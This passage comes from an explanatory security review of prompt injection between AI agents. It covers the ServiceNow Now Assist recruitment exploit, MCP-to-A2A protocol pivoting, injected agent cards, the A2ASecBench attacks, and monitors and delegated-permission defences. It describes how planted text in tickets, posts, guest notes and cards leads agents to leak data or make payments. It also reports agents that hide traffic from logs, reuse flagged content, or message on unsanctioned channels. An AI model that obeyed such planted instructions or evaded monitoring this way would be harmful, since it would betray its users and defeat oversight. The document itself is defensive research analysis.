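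| SAIGuard | A risky message before delivery | The message and every agent's recorded state | The message | Clean training data and, for rewriting, an honest sender | Nothing after a message it misses |

All four need a nearly complete view of the system. If two agents also exchange notes through a shared file that nobody logs, an attack can pass through that file without appearing in the graph. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor with wider visibility also holds sensitive material from every agent. Monitoring by neighbours avoids putting all this material in one place, but each neighbour sees only a small part of the attack's route.

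The logs must also be accurate. A hijacked agent that writes its own log can leave out the message that would reveal the attack, so software outside the agents should record the traffic. Yang and colleagues include an attacker who controls the logging service in their list of possible attackers. In the SentinelAgent paper, He and colleagues assume that the monitor is never compromised, but they concede that its language model is vulnerable to hostile text, which it must read to do its job. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard convert messages to vectors and do not follow instructions, but an attacker could still search for wording that gets a low score.

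A monitor can learn what is normal only if the system stays much the same. A new supplier, a different model or a change in an agent's role can alter both the routes messages take and their style. If the company retrains the monitor on recent logs, the monitor learns to treat any unnoticed attack in them as normal. Without retraining, false alarms increase as the work changes.

Agreement between agents is also hard to interpret. Five agents may give the same wrong answer because an attacker persuaded them, or because they run on the same model and read the same mistaken page. Yang and colleagues warn that such agreement is weak evidence of independent support for the answer. Asking an agent with a different model and different sources would help distinguish these explanations, but it requires another agent. Harmless-looking messages can also hide coordination that content checks miss.

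Cutting a link or blocking a message does not undo the effects of earlier messages. If the reader's false condition is already in shared memory, another agent may retrieve it even after the monitor has blocked the reader. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment. To recover, the company would have to find every note, plan and permission derived from the false condition, correct or withdraw each one, and check that none still affects the agents. A log of who sent what to whom would show where to look, but the company could not take back the price list the supplier had already received.

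## Injection between agents in deployed systems

Almost all the attacks described so far took place in experiments. Less evidence comes from deployed systems, and most of it is from researchers who attacked a commercial product to show that it was possible.

Attackers already plant instructions for AI systems on public web pages. Google's April 2026 study of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, found examples including pranks, attempts to raise a site's search ranking and attempts to steal data. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites the study's finding that malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures count planted text, not how many agents read it, obeyed it or passed it on. SC Media describes the threat as still mostly theoretical because the best-known examples are demonstrations, and says it knows of no large company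 that has suffered a widely publicised disaster from it.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can ask one another for help even if no administrator has put them in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, then head of research on cloud software at the security firm AppOmni, found in tests that an attacker could exploit this feature to steal data (The Hacker News, November 2025).

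AppOmni describes how Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he submitted a ticket containing an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his own, with help from other agents if necessary.

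When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the system brought in the agent that could change records, and the confidential text appeared in the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator, and he could also email record contents to an outside address.

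The ticket's text crossed one trust boundary when an administrator's agent read it and a second when the request reached an agent that could change records, even though one organisation owned both agents. Agents in Now Assist normally have the rights of the person who starts the conversation, so they could open the confidential ticket, although the person who wrote the instruction could not.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The language models that ServiceNow offered supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically, and agents could discover each other once published. When a task needed another agent, an orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable one. There was no check on whether the administrator had asked for the task.

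A single agent with both sets of tools might have failed in the same way. Discovery mattered because it gave the ticket-reading agent access to an ability it lacked. SC Media describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. The ticket-reading agent followed this rule on its own, because it could not change records. A company would have to apply the rule to every group of agents that can call one another.

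### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and the company updated its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, and told The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

ServiceNow has a reasonable case, because discovery is useful and customers can change the settings. But documenting a default protects only customers who know about it, and AppOmni found that administrators often did not realise their agents had been grouped into a team.

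AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. The attack works only if the tools run without such approval, so an approval step would have let the administrator stop it by refusing the change. But the administrator might not have noticed anything wrong, because an update to a ticket looks routine while an agent is working on that ticket, unless the approval request also shows that the new text came from a confidential ticket.

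AppOmni also advises separating agents into teams, each containing only the agents needed for one kind of task. With this separation, the ticket-reading agent could not have recruited the agent that changed records, even if no filter had recognised the injection. An injected agent could still misuse the tools available within its own team.

AppOmni's last recommendation is to compare the tools used in a task with the original request, much as a route monitor does. AppOmni has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells AgentGuard, a monitoring product for Now Assist that AppOmni (2025) announced on 19 November. Customers can change the other settings without buying AgentGuard.

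ServiceNow could also reduce an agent's rights after it reads text from somebody with fewer rights. After reading the ordinary user's ticket, the agents could then have opened only tickets that both this user and the administrator could read, so the copying would have failed. But this rule would also stop an administrator from using an agent to compare tickets from 20 employees, because none of those employees may read the others' tickets.

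### Injected posts on Moltbook

Moltbook connects agents that belong to different people, many of them running on the OpenClaw framework. When one owner's agent reads a post by another owner's agent, the text crosses a trust boundary. Moltbook also provides evidence of injection attempts outside a researcher's control, which the ServiceNow test does not.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that about 0.3% of the posts they searched there were self-spreading. Reposting dropped once the original posters stopped, which suggests that most of these ideas could not keep spreading unaided. The missing protection was for the reading agent, or software in front of it, to check whether the agent's owner wanted it to repeat the post.

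The low rate of reposting does not rule out other harm, because an agent that leaked a password or deleted a file after reading a post might never have written about it on Moltbook. Only the agent's owner would have the logs needed to find such harm.

OpenClaw could also pass an instruction from the agent that read a post to other agents. A subagent that inherits its parent's chat history could receive the text of a malicious post without visiting Moltbook, and a filter on posts would not check the text again.

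Stolen accounts and exposed databases are a separate problem on such a network. Someone with the key to an agent's account can post in its name without deceiving any language model. The operator can secure the database and replace the key, but if the thief has already posted an injected instruction, a new key will not remove it from the agents that have read it.

### Protocol pivoting

In protocol pivoting, an attacker gains influence through one agent protocol and uses it to reach abilities available only through another. The term appears in *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint published in May, which attributes the problem to designers who assumed that their protocol would operate alone. It describes three routes:

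- An attacker who enters through MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, gains further privileges when an agent delegates work through A2A.
- A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and gains access to tools connected through MCP.
- Injected text that arrives through one protocol influences what an agent does through the other.

The concern is slightly older than the term. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (March 2026) argued that no existing security framework examined the point where a system translates between two agent protocols.

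The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who publishes under the surname Syed, developed the idea in an Internet-Draft, a temporary working document for the body that sets internet standards. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, sets out four steps:

1. An injected instruction enters text that an agent reads.
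2. The instruction makes the agent use an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to another agent, which inherits the trust given to the first.
4. That agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Suppose a company's assistant reads a supplier's web page that contains an injected instruction. The assistant looks up the company's stock levels through MCP and sends them to a purchasing agent through A2A. The purchasing agent then reveals them to the supplier during a negotiation. The stock database can confirm that the request came from the assistant, and the purchasing agent can confirm who sent the task, but neither check shows that an employee wanted the supplier to know the stock levels.

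Benchmarks tend to test the protocols separately too. MCPHunt follows data between MCP servers, and A2ASecBench tests attacks at different stages of A2A. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) is an exception because it tracks data from a local MCP result into a message to a remote A2A agent.

### The affected vendors and their fixes

By June, Syed had tested his scanning tool only on servers built to contain known weaknesses, and had left tests on production systems for later. In October, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (iXBT, 2026) reported that he had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with six organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. These were a researcher's demonstrations,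 and a flaw in a tool that Google supplies does not mean that anyone broke into Google's own systems.

According to iXBT, the attacks relied on agents trusting tasks passed on by other agents. In some demonstrations, a server then sent requests to internal addresses that the attacker could not reach from outside, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a flaw of this kind, with a severity score of 8 out of 10. The tool could follow a redirect from a web address into the internal network without properly checking the destination. Google added lists of permitted address ranges and blocked unsafe destinations. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored 2.7 out of 10, and Rapid7 fixed it in September.

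The organisation that runs such a tool also owns the internal services at risk. The attacker's text enters that organisation's network through a tool call, and in Google's case, the final address was not checked. A severity score for that flaw does not measure how likely an agent is to pass on an injected instruction.

Syed's draft explains why such address checks can fail. A website's name may lead to a permitted address when the software checks it and to an internal one when the software connects moments later. Syed therefore recommends checking the address when the software connects, and again for every redirect. He also recommends using the operating system to restrict the server's outgoing connections, so that the restriction still holds if the tool's own check fails.

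Google's fix works even if a model has been completely deceived. But it doesn't cover messages between agents, and it would not stop an injected agent from requesting confidential data from an internal database it is allowed to use. Every developer of an MCP server must also make similar fixes. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency concludes that safe default behaviour depends on careful implementation, clearer specifications and better testing tools.

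### Is it just prompt injection?

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to iXBT. He is right about how it starts, because Syed's sequence would end at its first step if no agent could be injected.

The protocols may also work as designed during an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent caused an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations. The attack broke no protocol rule and gained no extra privileges, so checks for rule violations or privilege escalation would have missed it.

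The separate term is still useful because it highlights restrictions that disappear between protocols. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that an application has full control over the MCP servers it uses, while an A2A agent is an independent peer whose internal state is hidden by design. The sender cannot verify what that agent does with the data or credentials it receives. Syed is less confident about control within MCP. The application relies on the server to limit what its tools do, and the server relies on the application to check its inputs, but he writes that both often fail to do so.

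Vervier's description suggests making each model harder to inject, but Syed's suggests attaching limits to the task as well. A purchasing agent that receives stock figures would also receive a rule against sending them outside the company. Software would have to enforce that rule, because the agent could ignore an instruction to keep the figures private. The company can impose such software on its own agents but not on the supplier's.

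### Effects that outlast the message

Blocking the original message does little once an agent has acted on it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* studies A2A-TIBA, an attack that needs an agent to carry out only one instruction. The remaining steps proceed without the agent, so removing the instruction from its memory would not stop them.

Memory can also preserve the influence of text that an agent read days earlier. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks by research teams over ten days in July 2026, including one that poisoned memory. In another 2026 experiment, eight worlds of ten agents each reportedly ran for 16 days. Agents warned others about malicious content but sometimes used it anyway, and one agent revisited a stored address about 46 hours later.

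By then, a filter on the original message would have had nothing to inspect, because the address came from storage. The warnings may not have helped because, if an agent stores a warning and an address as separate memories, a later search can return the address without the warning. A monitor that examines each conversation separately would also fail to connect the visit with the message that caused it.

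The table gives examples of what an injection can leave behind and what the owner would have to repair.

| What changed | Example | Why blocking messages is not enough | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The stored address in the 16-day experiment | An agent can retrieve it during a later task | Delete it and any notes based on it |
| Records | Confidential text copied into a ServiceNow ticket | The attacker can open the ticket | Remove the text and treat it as disclosed |
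| Permissions | An administrator role given to a malicious user | The user no longer needs an agent | Withdraw the role and review its use |
| Programs | Software that an OpenClaw subagent set to start at login | The computer runs it again | Remove the program and its startup entry |
| New agents | A subagent that inherited its parent's chat history | It has its own copy of the instruction | Stop it and start again from a clean prompt |

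An attacker who still has an administrator role can plant the instruction again after staff clean the agents' memories. Staff should therefore withdraw permissions and stop unknown programs before they clean the memories and restart the agents.

Deleting one note from an agent's memory may not be enough, because agents write new notes from old ones. Suppose an agent summarises ten notes, one of which contains a malicious address. If the summary includes the address, deleting the original note leaves a copy. A record of the summary's sources would let the software delete the summary and write a new one from the nine clean notes. Without that record, staff would have to search for the address, and they could miss a conclusion that depended on the bad note but didn't include the address.

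The owner could instead restore every agent to a saved state from before the attack. That would be simpler, but after a delay like the 46-hour one it would discard nearly two days of legitimate work. It would also not undo the attack's effects on outside systems. A sent email would remain in the recipient's inbox, and a new administrator would keep that role unless the saved state included the system that stores permissions.

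Some protections work even if the company has not found every copy. If the company blocks a malicious address in its network, an agent that later retrieves the address cannot connect to it. The company can also make new permissions expire automatically, which limits how long an unnoticed change can do harm. Neither measure would stop an agent from acting on false information, such as a made-up condition for renewing a contract, because the agent can do so through permitted addresses and with its normal permissions.

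Repairs based on logs also depend on recording every channel between the agents, and a filter protects only the channels it covers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

Staff therefore need to keep watching the agents after the repairs. They could give the restored agents ordinary tasks and look for attempts to use the old address, recreate the deleted notes or regain the withdrawn permissions. A one-day test would have missed the agent that returned after 46 hours.

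## Defending a network that nobody runs

A company can repair its system after an injection because it can read its agents' logs, restart the agents and change their permissions. In a decentralised network, each owner can do this only for its own agents.

Most of the defences described so far need one party with power over more than its own agents. Paul and Nandy's boundary filters protect every agent only if somebody installs them everywhere. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard read all the agents' messages and contain an attack by cutting an agent's links. Signatures require agreement on whose keys to trust, and a claim that a system tolerates two bad agents requires a fixed list of members. In an open network, a hotel, for example, can only filter what reaches its own agents and refuse to deal with outside agents it distrusts.

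Few open agent networks exist yet. Under the A2A protocol, an agent describes itself in a public file called an agent card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million web domains for these files and found 310 valid ones. Their search would have missed agents listed only in private directories, so the real number is higher. Most of the evidence on open networks still comes from test systems and designs that have not been built.

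### A booking that crosses three owners

Suppose a traveller asks a travel agency's agent to reserve a hotel room for no more than €300. The agency's agent sends the booking request to the hotel's agent, which reads the hotel's guest notes. An earlier guest has planted an instruction there, disguised as hotel policy, to take a €900 guarantee and pay it into an outside account. The hotel's agent then tells a payment firm's agent to make the payment.

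| Step | Who could check it | What that owner knows | What that owner does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller makes the request | Travel agency | The request and the €300 limit | What other owners' agents will do |
| The agency's agent chooses the hotel's agent | Travel agency | The hotel's agent card | Whether the agent behaves as the card describes |
| The hotel's agent reads the guest notes | Hotel | The planted text | What the traveller agreed to, unless the agency passed it on |
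| The hotel's agent orders the payment | Hotel and payment firm | A valid order from a known hotel | In the payment firm's case, the limit and the guest notes |
| The receipt reaches the agency | Travel agency | Both the €900 and the limit | Why the amount changed |

Only the hotel can catch the injection where it enters, and the payment firm has the last chance to stop the payment. The agency has the figure that would expose the fraud, but it sees the amount paid only after the money has gone. The payment could still go through even if all three ran their own checks correctly.

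### What A2A authenticates

An agent card lists the agent's name, address, skills and accepted login methods. The A2A specification allows the owner to sign the card but does not require it. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, Ghumare (2026) warns that after verifying the signature, a client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. An impostor can copy a trusted agent's card, change only the address and sign the copy with its own key. The travel agency would notice only if it already knew which key to expect, and A2A has no standard registry where it could look that up.

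An attacker may also act before the agency has a card to check. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an agent that asks a network for help summarising email. An adversary forges a reply and so introduces a malicious agent into the system.

Once two agents are in contact, A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation. The travel agency's agent may look up its own bookings, for example, but not another agency's. Each owner decides what the check allows. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that these rules are difficult to write because an A2A request has no field for the requested skill or operation. The receiver has to infer it from the text. If the hotel's agent writes "please secure the reservation", the payment firm's agent must work out that this means taking money.

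Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. If another agent requested the task, that agent can pause its own task and pass the question back until it reaches a person. In the example, the payment firm's agent could pause and send the question back through the hotel's agent and the agency's agent to the traveller, who would probably refuse to pay €900. This would be a good defence here, although the hijacked hotel agent might reword the question.

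The specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It only rules out some assumptions, such as that one approval also covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare adds that the traveller should send any password or token directly to the agent that needs it, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it. Owners can define the missing rules in extensions to the protocol, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance.

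### Injected text in an agent card

The client's language model reads the card's descriptions to decide which agent to use, so an injection in a card can reach the model before the agents exchange any messages. Two people independently labelled the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected, then settled their ten disagreements. They judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for AI systems to recommend its publisher's product over rival products.

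The researchers built SecCard, which checks an agent's card before a client chooses the agent. It tests the card's format, applies fixed rules to look for signs such as hidden characters and suspicious addresses, and has a separate language model judge the text. That model has no tools or memory, so an injection that succeeds against it can only corrupt its verdict.

The result depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, about 129. On 260 attack cards written by another model, the share caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. A company could require the best of these models throughout its own system, but in an open network each owner chooses which model to use, and an attacker can look for owners with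 weak ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work.

SecCard judges only the card. A hotel's agent with an honest card can still read a poisoned guest note an hour later.

### Six attacks on the official A2A samples

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested travel, healthcare and finance versions of a system based on the A2A project's own sample code. In each version, a host agent passed users' requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then added NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filtering product, between the user and the system. The table gives the range of attack success across the three versions.

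| Attack | What happens | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | An agent must find the genuine card among ten altered copies | 82–83% | Not reported |
| Capability cloaking | A remote agent has abilities that its card does not list | 100% | Not reported |
| Half-open task flooding | Many tasks wait for replies that never come | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Agents pass a task round in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
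| Request forgery | A remote agent opens an internal address that a user supplied | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | A remote agent returns a document containing a script | 100% | 91–94% |

The guardrails helped most against request forgery, in which the suspicious address is visible in the user's own request. They stopped fewer than one in ten attempts at script injection, in which the danger comes from a remote agent. This fits the earlier evidence that filtering the user's input does little about text that enters elsewhere.

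Some of the rates are less bad than they sound. Picking one of the 11 cards at random would be wrong 91% of the time, so the models did slightly better than chance, and the text may not contain the answer. Five models took the spoofing test, and Grok 4 did best. Checking a known signing key would be more sensible than asking a language model to compare descriptions.

Capability cloaking counted as successful if the system did not detect the hidden abilities. A2A deliberately lets agents keep their internal workings private, so an ordinary client is unlikely to detect them. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. When one of the agents was cloaked, scores fell by 17 percentage points in travel, 28 in healthcare and 21 in finance. Script injection counted as successful if the returned document contained the researchers' marker, whether or not a browser ran the script.

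The samples are demonstrations from before version 1.0, and their developers did not harden them for business use. The weaknesses do not seem specific to A2A, since all six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on ANP, another agent protocol. Li and colleagues showed that the samples have poor protection against several kinds of dishonest participant. But none of the six attacks tested whether one owner's agent would obey an instruction planted in another owner's agent, so injection between agents with different owners was left largely untested.

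### Carrying a permission from one owner to the next

Before an agent can use a permission at another company, that company has to know whose agent it is. Usually, a firm registers each agent with each partner in advance, so a firm with 20 agents and 50 partners would need 1,000 registrations. Under a draft internet standard that AGNTCY describes, the agent instead uses a web address as its identifier. The partner fetches the agent's public key from that address, which ties the agent to a domain that somebody demonstrably controls.

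BlockA2A is more elaborate. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, which needs no central issuer, and can prove with a cryptographic key that the identifier is its own. A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, stores evidence of what the agents did. Programs on the blockchain control what each agent can access. *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents the same designers' next system, reports that BlockA2A defended against a range of attacks and worked with A2A. The new design drops the blockchain, partly so that it can run on small devices and on networks cut off from the internet.

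A permanent record would help the traveller prove that the hotel's agent ordered the €900 payment. The record alone would not have stopped the order, because the hijacked agent would have used its real identity.

To stop the payment, the payment firm needs the traveller's limit in a form the hotel's agent cannot alter. Agentic JWT, proposed in 2025, adapts the signed tokens that many websites use for logins. A token ties the agent's action to what the user asked for, and includes a fingerprint of the agent's prompt, tools and settings so a service can detect changes to them. The tie to the user's request is more useful than the fingerprint, which would not reveal the injection in the guest notes because that text changes what the agent reads but leaves its configuration the same.

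In AGNTCY's example, a permission limited to one task could list the person who approved it, the agents acting for that person, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. It might allow one payment of up to €300 for this booking, to the hotel's own account, until six o'clock. Ordinary software at the payment firm could check the signature and compare the order with these terms. It would reject the €900 order because both the amount and the account break the terms, even though the hotel's agent had been completely deceived.

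Each agent should be able to narrow the permission before passing it on, but never to widen it. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the traveller allowed, *P*₁ what the agency passes to the hotel and *P*₂ what the hotel passes to the payment firm, the payment firm has to confirm that

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

The hotel could then authorise a deposit of €100 out of the €300, but not one of €900. To confirm that a deposit was authorised, the payment firm needs a record of each handover, which may reveal business terms that the others prefer to keep private. The hotel would also learn that the traveller was willing to pay €300 and could raise its price to €299. The agency can avoid this by agreeing the price first and issuing a permission for exactly that amount.

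AGNTCY does not yet issue permissions of this kind. Its software enforces rules on which tools an agent may use at all, and requires human approval where the owner wants it. A resource server can easily check an action against a spending limit, but AGNTCY accepts that no server can check one against the user's overall aim, because that aim is free text, such as "find somewhere my mother would like".

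### Taking the permission back

If the traveller cancels the trip, the agency can delete its copy of the permission, but the hotel and the payment firm still have theirs. The simplest remedy is to make permissions expire quickly. A permission that lasts ten minutes stays usable for at most ten minutes after the traveller withdraws it, but the agency has to renew it during a long negotiation.

The payment firm could instead ask the issuer whether the permission is still valid each time someone uses it. This is faster, but the issuer learns when and where the traveller's agents are doing business. The check also fails if the issuer's server is down. If a chain has three issuers, each independently reachable 99% of the time, all three are reachable about 97% of the time, so the payment firm would have to delay or refuse about 3% of valid orders.

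Withdrawing a permission must also cancel any permissions derived from it. If the hotel has already issued its own permission for the €100 deposit, that permission must refer back to the traveller's, or the payment firm will not know that the traveller's has been withdrawn. A reasonable compromise would be to have permissions for small payments expire quickly and to check with every issuer before large payments, though neither measure recovers money that has already been paid.

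### Agents that check their peers

Without a central monitor, agents can check one another. In PeerGuard, a 2025 defence against agents with hidden malicious behaviour, each agent reads the others' reasoning and looks for steps that do not support the answer. A compromised agent that must reach the attacker's answer may give poor reasons for it.

This suits a team of agents that debate questions and show their reasoning, but agents with different owners may not show theirs. A hotel, for example, has good commercial reasons not to explain how it sets prices. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* lists "opaque execution" among A2A's guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations.

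Sound reasoning from a false premise would also pass the check. If hotel policy did require a €900 guarantee, ordering one would be correct, and the payment firm's agent cannot open the guest notes to verify the premise. The checking agent also has to read text from a possibly hijacked peer, so the same text might hijack it too.

### Scoring agents on their past behaviour

Trust scores take more evidence into account than one conversation. Ev-Trust and DynaTrust are two designs that revise an agent's trustworthiness as it behaves well or badly. An older and simpler rule, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online markets in 2002, shows how such scoring works:

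*T* = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

Here *g* is the number of good dealings with an agent and *b* the number of bad ones. A newcomer starts at 0.5. Suppose the payment firm accepts orders from any agent that scores at least 0.9, without further checks. A new agent reaches that score after eight good dealings, since 9/10 = 0.9.

An agent with 98 good dealings has a score of 0.99. One fraud lowers this to 99/101, or about 0.98, and the score falls below 0.9 only after the eleventh fraud. The firm can react faster by giving more weight to recent or expensive dealings. But if the score drops sharply after one bad report, an attacker can ruin an honest rival's score with one false complaint.

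Attackers can also start again under a new name. A fraudster could make eight cheap, honest bookings, steal once, abandon the identity and repeat. If the fraudster's own agents can report good dealings with one another, the fraudster doesn't even have to pay for the eight bookings. Making newcomers wait longer or pay a deposit makes this fraud harder, but it also makes it harder for honest small hotels to join.

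The trust score helps least against the injection in the hotel example. The hotel's agent may have handled thousands of bookings honestly until it read the guest note, so a high score would make the payment firm more likely to accept the fraudulent order. The score estimates how an owner's agent usually behaves, which is weak evidence that this order is authorised when anyone can put text in front of the agent.

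### One third of how many?

Computer scientists have studied since the early 1980s how machines can agree when some of them lie or fail. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease presented the question in 1982 as a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. In the classical result, *n* participants can agree despite *f* faulty ones only if

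*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Fewer than one third of the participants may therefore be faulty. On a network that can delay messages for an unpredictable time, such as the internet, this limit applies even if participants sign their messages.

Seven agents with two bad ones satisfy the condition. Suppose a decision needs five votes, and the two bad agents tell some of the honest agents to approve an order and the rest to reject it. At least one side then has no more than two of the five honest agents. Even with both bad agents' votes, that side has at most four, so the system can't both approve and reject the order.

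Now the owner of the bad agents registers two more, so four of the nine agents are bad and the same five are honest. A system designed for nine agents would normally require six votes. The four bad agents can vote to approve with two of the honest agents and vote to reject with the other three, which gives six votes to approve and seven to reject. Each honest group treats its result as the network's decision, and the group that approved may already have sent the money.

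Security researchers call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about the fraction of bad agents is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member and how agents created during a run acquire trust. A cryptographic identifier does not solve this problem, because one owner can create as many keys as it likes. Somebody has to limit admission, for example by verifying companies or charging for each identity, and whoever does so holds some of the central power that the network was meant to avoid.

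### Votes that are not independent

Voting may fail even if every agent has a different, honest owner. Suppose five agents vote on whether an order is safe, and an injection has a 10% chance of fooling each of them. If the agents fail independently, the injection fools a majority only about 0.9% of the time. If all five run on the same model and fail together, it fools them 10% of the time, as often as it would fool a single agent. Real systems probably fall between these figures. A developer within one company can choose five different models, but an owner in an open network may not know which models the others use.

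Classical agreement methods also ensure only that honest participants accept the same value, which is a narrower aim than safety. All nine agents could agree that the hotel's agent had ordered €900, and the order would still be a fraud. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that free-form language between autonomous agents lies outside the threats these methods were designed for. Two honest agents can receive the same text and interpret it as different orders.

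### Privacy, free text and who pays

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define multi-agent systems to include both cooperative teams and decentralised groups whose members may have different objectives. They argue that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Their agenda includes provenance, protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution. In an open network, several of these security goals conflict.

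Wider monitoring would help detect attacks that involve several owners' agents, but whoever did the monitoring would hold the travellers' itineraries, the hotels' prices and the payment records. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look the same as harmless ones, even to an observer who reads everything. If that is right, owners could give up most of their privacy and still miss some collusion. Owners could instead share only reports of confirmed fraud and the orders concerned, which would detect less but expose much less private data.

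The second conflict is over free text, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider both essential for agents to handle varied tasks and a source of the new threats. Fixed fields like those of the firewalls suit a hotel price but not a joint design project, and owners would first have to agree on the fields. But owners need not use fixed fields for everything. Agents could discuss the trip in prose, while the payment firm ignored the prose and acted only on an amount, an account and a signed permission.

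The third is about money. Suppose a filter on guest notes costs the hotel €5,000 a year and prevents €20,000 of fraud, but travellers and the payment firm would bear €18,000 of that loss. The filter is worth buying for the network, but the hotel would save only €2,000 and so lose €3,000 by buying it. Li and colleagues advise agents to protect their peers as well as themselves, and the host agent in their tests was well placed to do this because it relayed both bad addresses and bad documents. Advice alone will not persuade an owner to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. The payment firm could charge fraud back to the hotel whose agent sent the order, or refuse unfiltered hotels. Either rule would make the filter worth buying for the hotel, though large firms could also use such rules to shut out small competitors.

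Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want researchers to prepare now, while the protocols are still changing, for threats that networks of agents make possible but that few people have yet observed. Experience with A2A supports acting early. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 broke every program written to read version 0.3 messages, and the JavaScript tools took four months to support the new version. Such changes would be far harder once thousands of companies depended on the protocol.

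Researchers who prepare too early may solve the wrong problem. Yang and colleagues observe that interaction between agents does not always make a system less secure, and they ask for comparisons that isolate its effect. Only a few hundred public agent cards exist, so nobody knows which attacks will be common. Spending limits and short-lived permissions are still worth building, because they also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes and stolen accounts. An elaborate system to detect secret collusion is harder to justify on present evidence.

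### What a test of an open network would need

Yang and colleagues list evaluating open systems as an unsolved problem in the field, and observe that many tests keep conditions such as membership fixed throughout a run. Newer protocol benchmarks go further in other ways. AIP-Bench, described in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), followed a payment hijack through several stages on commercial agent platforms, but it did not test a network whose members come and go.

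The table sets out how such a test would differ from a closed one.

| Feature | Closed test | Open-network test |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A fixed list | Agents join, leave and return under new names during the run |
| Configuration | One team sets up every agent | Separate teams choose their own models, prompts and filters, and some install none |
| Information | The defence can use all the messages | Each owner's defence sees only its own traffic |
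| Attacker | A fixed number of bad agents | A budget for buying identities and revising attacks |
| Permissions | They last for the whole run | An owner withdraws one partway through |
| Harm | One rate for the whole system | Losses to each owner, including owners that never met the attacker |

The evaluators would need a complete record for scoring but would have to keep it from the defences. They should also have separate teams write the agents' prompts, because a single team may give every agent a style or assumptions that real competitors would not share.

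In the hotel example, the evaluators would plant an instruction in the hotel's notes and check whether money left the traveller's account. They could then repeat the run with all three agents under one owner, and again with a single agent doing the whole job. *Agent-Canary-Mas* uses similar matched pairs, keeping the model, topology, tools and connections the same so that a difference in outcome has a known cause. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) also recommends testing both single agents and chains of agents, and averaging over repeated runs because results vary.

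The score should include the attacker's costs. "Safe with up to 20% bad agents" means little if the attacker can double its share for a few euros. An owner would learn more from "an attacker had to spend €4,000 on identities to steal €1,000", provided the evaluators stated the price of an identity and tried several prices. The evaluators should also count the honest newcomers that the network refused and the bookings it failed to complete, because otherwise a network that admitted nobody would get a perfect score.

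A test of withdrawal could record when the traveller cancelled and when any agent last accepted the permission. A design meant to limit permissions to ten minutes would fail if the payment firm accepted a derived permission two hours later. The test would have to run long enough to detect this, with at least one owner's server offline for part of the time.
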